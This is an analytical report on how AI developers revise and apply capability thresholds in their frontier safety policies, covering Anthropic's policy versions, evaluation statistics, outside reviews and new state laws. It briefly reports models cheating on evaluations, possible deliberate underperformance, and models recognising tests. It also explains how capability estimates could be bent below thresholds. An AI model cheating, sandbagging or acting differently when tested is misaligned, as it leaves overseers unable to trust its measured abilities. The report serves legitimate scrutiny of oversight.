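In July 2026, version 3.4 added a requirement that progress be at least twice its fastest pace from before AI helped much with research. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by at most 10 points a year in that earlier period. Progress has since become harder, and the index now rises by 10 points a year with AI's help but would rise by only 5 without it. That would count as a doubling under version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5. To meet version 3.4's added requirement, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year.

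Anthropic had a coherent reason for the change. It wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones at an ever-faster pace. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there is less reason to expect progress to accelerate. The comparison with past progress also brought back some of what version 3.0 had measured. But it could only make the threshold harder to cross than it was under version 3.1. The same is true of another edit, which required further acceleration to seem "likely" instead of possible.

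Anthropic's models were very close to the threshold when the new version took effect on July 8. The company's next Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated that figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

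If METR measured the 1.97 against the higher of the two reference points, the version 3.1 test would have given at least 1.97 and possibly more than 2. The July revision could therefore have changed the outcome, but no calculation under the old wording is public.

Models were further from meeting the other half of the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a test of whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Its best internal model scored 62.8%.

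The estimates were no clearer by the fall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

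On November 10, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the announcement, which appeared in the documents for the company's planned share offering. Eight days before, Anthropic had warned in a previous version of the documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It maintained that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

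This is good evidence against the simplest version of the re-baselining charge. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer results or rewritten the definition again. Instead, Anthropic used the wording it had introduced in April to count expected progress. But version 3.0 had made the declaration less consequential by removing the risk of a pause.

### The biological and chemical thresholds

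The May 2026 revision made the threshold for novel weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Under version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Version 3.3 tightened the rule by lowering the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it also introduced the current test, under which a model has to stand in for a scarce world-leading specialist. A model could give a team significant help in many ways without replacing such a specialist, so this part of the change probably loosened the rule. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it was concerned about. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety reports closely, accepts that replacing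 scarce expertise is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries about considering only that scenario.

Anthropic was finding these dangers hard to measure. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models come out before they finish. This difficulty supports Anthropic's claim that the early thresholds were badly specified, though it doesn't show which new wording would be best.

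Version 3.0 had also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, and references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, but GovAI suggests the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

### The dropped pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause unilaterally.

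Anthropic changed its required safeguards along with the commitment. Under the old policy, it would have needed security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4 for models at higher capability levels. That level is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now recommends it for the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It did not lower the safeguards already in place.

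Anthropic's main defense is that a company acting alone can't control the overall danger. If it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose influence and the ability to study the most capable models, and the world might be no safer. It had hoped that crossing thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible without government help. RAND considered Security Level 5, a standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

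This argument is weak because a pause commitment is meant for the case in which a company can't build adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic was facing that case when it concluded that it might not be able to meet the higher standards. The point about competitors is stronger, because a pause by one company may not reduce the total risk. But that problem wasn't new either, since the old policy already had an escape clause about competitors in a footnote.

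GovAI considers arguments for and against dropping the commitment. It thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because such a release will no longer bring the same public scrutiny. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that describes a danger and then justifies going ahead is much less likely to alarm anyone. Anthropic had also let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

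Even so, GovAI came to see the rewrite more favorably. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the company had kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI preferred an open admission that the commitment was unrealistic, along with Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals.

Anthropic calls this list its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company has met some of them. By April 2026 it had launched several ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an internal system for finding jailbreaks in October. The system was meant to match or exceed everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty program, and Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal, almost three months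 early. The system was also one of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the AI research threshold, so at least one of them was in place when the company declared that threshold met.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some had already made large revisions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 the company reduced the scale to two capability thresholds, high and critical, and allowed the release of a model above the high threshold if its safeguards were sufficient. The two versions were similar in substance because both took safeguards into account, but release now depended more directly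 on OpenAI's judgment of those safeguards.

OpenAI was then close to its high threshold for biology. In February 2025 it had reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it applied the safeguards for that threshold to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. Like Anthropic with ASL-3, OpenAI revised its rules shortly before they took effect and then applied the safeguards as a precaution.

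The April revision also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks. OpenAI's models had scored medium on persuasion, one level below where the old policy would have blocked their release. The company planned to handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

Google DeepMind moved the other way on a closely related risk. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. That February, it had added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. Google was tightening its policy while its models were approaching other thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level that precedes the threshold for help with cyberattacks.

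xAI is the clearest example of a company removing numbers, having dropped its draft virology score and then, in June 2026, both of its conditions for releasing a model. No one outside the company can tell from the policies whether a model was about to fail either condition.

### Telling re-baselining from learning

Under both explanations, companies would revise their thresholds as models approach them. A company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard has the most to gain from a revision at that point, and an honest company is most likely to discover that a definition is vague when it has to apply it. Anthropic, for example, had little reason to settle what "two years of progress" meant while its models were far from providing it.

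Mowshowitz thinks companies should be much more reluctant to change a rule when a model is about to cross a threshold, even if the rule now looks mistaken and keeping it has some drawbacks. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects companies to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have generally made sensible decisions about what to release. He concedes that companies would never make strict rules if they could never loosen them.

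The date someone proposed a change would be more informative than the date it took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for changes like those in version 3.0 for about a year, which suggests that Opus 4.6 did not prompt the rewrite as a whole. But his earlier push doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the lower research threshold two weeks after finding it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached it. Dated drafts and the test results the drafters had seen would help settle this.

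If companies changed their thresholds only to correct mistakes, some of the changes should make nearby thresholds stricter. Anthropic has tightened its policy many times, but mostly by adding thresholds for more distant abilities or new duties to report and seek review. The requirements it loosened were more often about to constrain the company, including the testing deadline, the insider standard and the lower research threshold. Two exceptions are the reduced damage level for novel weapons and the decision to count expected acceleration. On balance, the pattern fits a company that learned from applying its rules but was readier to act on lessons that made them less demanding.

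Thresholds written in words were no more stable than numerical ones. Anthropic's biological threshold had no number, but the company could still change it by replacing "significantly help" with a test of whether a model can substitute for a specialist. Such a change is harder to assess than a move from 25% to 30%, because readers have to work out which models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

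The most direct test would be to apply the old definitions to new models, much as the 2006 amendment exposed hidden cost growth by restoring original baselines. Anthropic could assess its latest models against the 2025 entry-level researcher threshold and calculate its July 2026 acceleration under version 3.1. If the models had crossed neither threshold, the revisions would look more like harmless clarifications. If they had crossed either one, the revision to that threshold would have spared Anthropic a consequence it had promised, whatever its reasons for the change. The current policy does not require Anthropic to publish either comparison.

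## Can a company's capability estimates be bent to keep a model below a threshold?

A company can bend its capability estimates because its own staff make nearly every choice between the first test and the final decision, and some of those choices can move a model across a threshold. No public evidence shows that a company has made these choices to keep a model below a threshold, and several companies have adopted safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed one. But a bent estimate would be harder to detect than a rewritten threshold, since anyone can compare two versions of a policy and hardly anyone outside the company sees how its staff ran a test.

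### From test to decision

Testers usually can't measure a dangerous ability directly. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of frontier safety policies, gave the example of a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so staff have to choose a proxy test, such as a virology exam or a laboratory exercise with harmless materials, and decide what score would be worrying. A model will look safe for longer if they choose a hard test.

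One of the four shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 concerned the tasks it used to test whether a model could work autonomously. Its original policy named placeholder tasks, but the company tested its model on different ones. Anthropic believed the new tasks better measured the standard behind the old ones, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also thought the policy was ambiguous about whether the switch required an amendment. Both points may be right, but an outsider would need the same model's scores on both sets of tasks to know whether the new set was harder to pass.

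The next choice is elicitation, or how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked two basic techniques, chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step before it answers) and best-of-N (letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best).

Letting a model try each task several times and counting any success, known as best-of-N, can move its score across a threshold. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It will score about 20% with one attempt per task and about 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with ten. A 50% threshold falls between the two scores. The higher score is more relevant if an attacker can check whether an answer works and try again. An attacker who can't check needs the first answer to be right, so the lower score is more relevant.

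Anthropic judged there was little risk it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track gaps in elicitation. But leaving out a useful technique nearly always lowers a score. These mistakes therefore don't cancel out, and most favor a company that wants its model to stay below the threshold.

Tests also need a safety buffer to cover some of the progress a model will make before the next test. Without one, a score just below a threshold is reassuring only about the model that was tested. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was meant to cover this progress, but in one area the company had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead of tests designed to establish the buffer.

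Testers then have to score the results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it caught the model cheating in many cases, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A tester could count a run with cheating as a failure, discard it, or investigate whether the model could have succeeded without cheating, and each choice would produce a different score.

Statistical assumptions can matter just as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's policy uses a different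 reference period, but its threshold is also a doubling. An analyst who wanted an estimate above or below 2 could have found a defensible assumption that produced it.

As tests become too easy, companies have to rely more on expert judgment. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were no longer informative by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. In informal polls that October, Anthropic staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be accurate, since a researcher who sets up an experiment faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

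Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. That decision is visible, but most of the discretion comes earlier, when staff choose the tasks, prompts and scoring rules. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable whatever the company intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its assessment.

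### How repeated testing can hide a crossing

Suppose a company must strengthen its safeguards if a model can solve at least 50% of a set of 100 tasks. Suppose also that its model has an independent 55% chance of solving each task. The model has crossed the threshold, but its score in a single run will vary by chance around an expected 55, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 tasks. It will score below 50 about 13% of the time.

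If the company runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, the chance of a result below 50 is 1 − 0.87³, or about 35%. The table shows how the risk of missing the crossing depends on what the company reports:

| Reported result | Chance that it falls below 50% |
|---|---|
| One run of 100 tasks | 13% |
| Lowest of three runs | 35% |
| Lowest of five runs | 51% |
| Average of three runs | 4% |
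| One run of 400 tasks | 2% |

A company could reach the 35% figure without anyone lying. A team might accept any score below 50 but treat a higher one as a possible mistake. After a high score, it checks the software, finds something to fix and runs the test again, up to three runs in total. Its chance of ending with a score below 50 is the same as if it had run all three tests and picked the lowest. Each rerun might be sensible on its own, because test software does fail, but the team biases the result by looking for faults only when it dislikes the score.

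The company can prevent this by committing to a test method before anyone sees a score. It would have to decide how many times to run the test, how to combine the results and what counts as a faulty run. It would also have to keep every score, including those from discarded runs, so that a reviewer could check whether it had followed the plan.

Fixing the method still leaves the 13% chance that a single run will miss the crossing. The company could reduce that risk by adding a margin, treating the model as below the threshold only if a model exactly at 50% would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low. The model would then have to score 41 or lower. A model with a true rate of 55% would do that in only about 0.3% of runs, and the lowest of three runs would be that low about 1% of the time.

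The margin also produces false alarms. A model with a true rate of 45% is below the threshold, but it will score above 41 about three-quarters of the time, so the company will usually have to add safeguards it does not need. On a larger test of 400 tasks, the same standard requires a score of 183 or lower (just under 46%), and the 45% model will score above that only about 36% of the time. A company that finds false alarms expensive therefore has a reason to pay for more tasks.

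Real scores differ from this example because models reliably solve some tasks and fail others. Repeated runs of one test therefore usually agree more closely than independent draws would, and the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of run.

Running more tests or adding tasks cannot correct for weak elicitation. Suppose poor prompting lowers the model's success rate from 55% to 48%. A single run falls below 50% about 62% of the time, and the average of three runs does so about 74% of the time, so extra testing makes the wrong answer look more certain. A margin only helps if it is wide enough to cover both chance and the ability that testers failed to draw out, and there is no formula for estimating that missed ability.

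### The pressure to find that a model is below the threshold

The best account of why staff might bend an estimate is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. It explains how the old policy affected the people who had to apply it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the old security standard for the higher capability thresholds in time unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or released models only in very limited settings. Anthropic's leaders also thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years.

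So a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would have done the public little good, because of what he calls a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. A company that paused there would probably look alarmist, and its competitors would carry on. Under these conditions he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," and similar pressure to find that the company's safeguards would be strong enough.

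According to GovAI, Anthropic gave the same problem as one of its official reasons for the rewrite. The incentive is plausible even without testimony, because the Pentagon's program offices faced a milder version of it and Congress responded by requiring independent cost estimates.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, had been pushing for the change for a year, and was defending it against people who thought the company had broken a promise. An account of harmful pressure under the old rules helps his case for the new ones. But a company employee has little to gain from admitting that staff felt pressed to reach a convenient answer, so the admission deserves some weight. His next claim, that he doesn't think Anthropic "actually made unreasonable calls", deserves less. An employee would probably write that whether or not it was true, and someone who had yielded to this kind of pressure might not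 have noticed.

One critic, a commenter called aysja, drew a different lesson from the same account, arguing that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Mowshowitz, who relays the argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that this would at least be a graceful failure, because the company noticed.

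When crossing a threshold has serious consequences, a company is tempted to avoid finding that its model has crossed it. Removing the consequences relieves that pressure but also makes the finding matter less. The pressure Karnofsky describes is equally a reason to keep the consequences and have someone else make the estimate.

Karnofsky predicted that staff would find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once a finding no longer threatened a pause. Later events give his prediction some support. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November it declared that it had met its AI research threshold. But its models also became much more capable that year, so an honest company might have reached the same conclusions under the old rules.

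### When companies assumed the worst

Companies do not always bend their capability estimates downward, and have sometimes resolved uncertainty in favor of caution. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI two months later adopted stronger safeguards against biological risks as a precaution, and Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a warning level for cyberattacks.

The safeguards were also a burden. To make its models resistant to jailbreaks, Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partners offering its models on other platforms to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached this level of protection without something like its policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

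Yet all three companies could accept these findings and still release their models. The same is true of Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, which came after it had dropped the pause commitment. These cases are good evidence that companies will report an unwelcome result when they can tolerate the consequences, but little evidence of what a company would do if the result meant halting its main business, the situation that worried Karnofsky.

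The May 2025 decision shows how long the uncertainty can last. Anthropic's policy then required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, much like the margin in the example above. It could no longer make a good enough case, so it added the safeguards. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

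By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing the evidence differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological tasks. It had also blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

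The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Amodei may have had newer trials or stronger models in mind, and blocked attempts show that some people want this help, not that the 2025 model could have provided it. Each statement also suited its author's argument, since Karnofsky was explaining why evidence of danger had failed to persuade anyone and Amodei was defending the company's record of costly precautions. Neither settles whether the May 2025 model had crossed the threshold. The decision was still reasonable, because Anthropic had to make it without knowing and a missed crossing could have been far worse than a false alarm.

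A cautious finding also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Because of the gap, it revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low".

### What outside reviewers found

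Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the evidence for them. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

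This makes the capability estimates more important. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, an underestimate of its abilities removes the main reason to think it safe.

The review would probably have missed such an underestimate. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that the company had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

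METR's review in May 2026 dealt more directly with capabilities. In its February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Without later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

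METR's second assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The most revealing discrepancy is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, whose own calculation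 gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement accurately summarized its best estimate, but it was misleading because readers could not tell that the company was almost at its threshold and thought it might have crossed it. Still, Anthropic gave METR the less convenient account, which a company trying to hide a crossing would have had good reason to withhold.

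METR had much better access for its wider study of Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, the company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask for or receive permission to test the unreleased models itself. It could reanalyze the scores and question the people who produced them, but it could not find out whether better elicitation would have raised the scores. For GPT-5, by contrast, METR ran its own evaluation and used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR more confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading.

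Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it applies most strongly to evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, which the public would need to judge this threshold.

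### How to tell gaming from honest error

To prove estimate gaming, an investigator would need evidence that staff chose a method because of the answer it gave. A record of discarded high scores would be enough, as would a message asking for a test that the model would fail. The defense record has one reported statement of this kind, from the manager who cut a helicopter order to avoid a critical breach. No comparable evidence about an AI company is public. Karnofsky's account shows there was pressure, which is a motive, but he denies that it changed any result.

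The known errors tend to favor the company. The missing elicitation techniques probably lowered scores, the survey error turned a blank into a negative answer, and the public wording in August described Anthropic as clearly below a threshold it might have crossed. But these are only a few cases, and reviewers concerned about safety are more likely to look for errors that hide danger than ones that exaggerate it. Anthropic itself also disclosed the elicitation problem. The pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it is too weak to show intent.

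Some disagreements would remain even if everyone were honest. METR's staff disagreed about how fast Anthropic was improving its models, even though they had no financial stake in keeping the answer below 2. When reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, an honest company and a dishonest one can report the same figure below the threshold.

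## What lets a company proceed after a threshold is crossed?

A company whose model crosses a threshold can normally proceed once it decides that its safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, it may be able to justify proceeding by pointing to a careless competitor, argue that its model adds little to the existing danger, or amend the policy. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies' own leaders and oversight bodies make all these decisions. Laws in California and the European Union, and soon in New York, make more of this process public and allow fines, but they let companies set the capability thresholds.

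### How Anthropic's escape clause widened

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop the catastrophe. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

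A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became widely available, but not because other companies' language models were already dangerous. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, let the company use a competitor's conduct as an excuse to lower its safeguards. GovAI traces the change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the new wording. A competitor now only had to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading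 the US government to regulate.

The new clause no longer required an imminent catastrophe or any prospect that AI would help prevent one. Anthropic could also act on a forecast about a competitor, and it no longer had to consult a government first.

The 2025 policy gave Anthropic another way to proceed that didn't depend on competitors. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some of the model's answers. They had to share the plan with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If even those measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if it could not protect the weights from theft, delete them. It expected to need these last steps only rarely.

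Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the escape clause, which was unnecessary now that the strictest safeguards had become recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

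Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps two commitments to delay development or release. Both apply only once the company has a model past its AI research threshold, or will soon have one:

- If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

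One close competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the first commitment, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Such doubt was a reason to keep the strong safeguards under the old clause, but under the new commitments it means that Anthropic has no duty to delay. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which doesn't oblige it to do so.

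These commitments are no longer just hypothetical, because Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold. But clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to find, since rivals such as OpenAI and Google are also building frontier models.

### Arguing that a model adds little risk

Under a marginal-risk argument, a model is acceptable because it adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic needs the approval of its Board and the Trust to rely heavily on such an argument. If it does so and thinks the industry's total risk is high, its public Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

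The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains an explicit escape clause based on competitors' behavior. If another developer builds or releases a model past one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of risk. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

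OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which set no limit on how far safeguards could fall and let the company act on a forecast. Fortune (2025) still reported criticism of OpenAI's provision when it appeared.

The other, less visible way is through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning competitors' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. The conditions in the escape clause don't apply to this assessment. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore help a model pass an ordinary review without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

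| Exit | Who decides | Whom the company must inform, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, extreme emergency (2023) | Board, after consulting the Trust | Governments, through consultation; the public, as far as possible, of the reasons |
| Anthropic, careless competitor (2024 to February 2026) | Board, after consulting the Trust | The public, of the overall risk from AI; the US government, of the case for regulation |
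| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument (current) | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, Board and Trust | The public, through a redacted Risk Report; at least 200 employees, through the full one |
| Anthropic, amending the policy (current) | Board, after consulting the Trust | The public, of the new text and the changes, by the day they take effect |
| OpenAI, careless competitor | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The public, of the adjustment and of evidence that its safeguards are still stronger |
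| OpenAI, competitors' models as baseline risk | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No separate announcement |

If a model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's framework requires it to halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that meet the standard for that level. OpenAI writes the specification itself. It must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do. The company expects to revise the framework before any of its models reaches this threshold.

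xAI hardly needs an escape clause, because its framework no longer has fixed release conditions from which to make an exception.

### Whether a company has used an escape clause

Anthropic appears never to have invoked its competitor clause. The changelog in its July 2026 policy records no such decision, and GovAI discusses the clause only as something Anthropic could have used. OpenAI's escape clause requires a public acknowledgment, so its use should be easy to detect, and no acknowledgment is known. If a company used competitors' models in an ordinary review, though, there might be no public trace.

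Amending its policy was easier for Anthropic than invoking the old clause, which required a particular competitor to be passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it turned its strictest security requirement into a recommendation on the general ground that other companies might not follow it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

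The power to amend is therefore the broadest way around the requirements in Anthropic's policy. Strict conditions on an escape clause offer limited protection if the Board can change the requirement itself. The main drawback of an amendment is publicity, which was considerable in this case.

### What the law adds

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models. GovAI notes that AI companies' own safety policies served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's rules.

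California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still raise a threshold, but it now risks a penalty if it ignores one.

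New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They and smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the state's public records law does not cover those reports, so officials may learn that a company's safeguards have failed while outsiders trying to judge its policy do not.

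Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It adds that the Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

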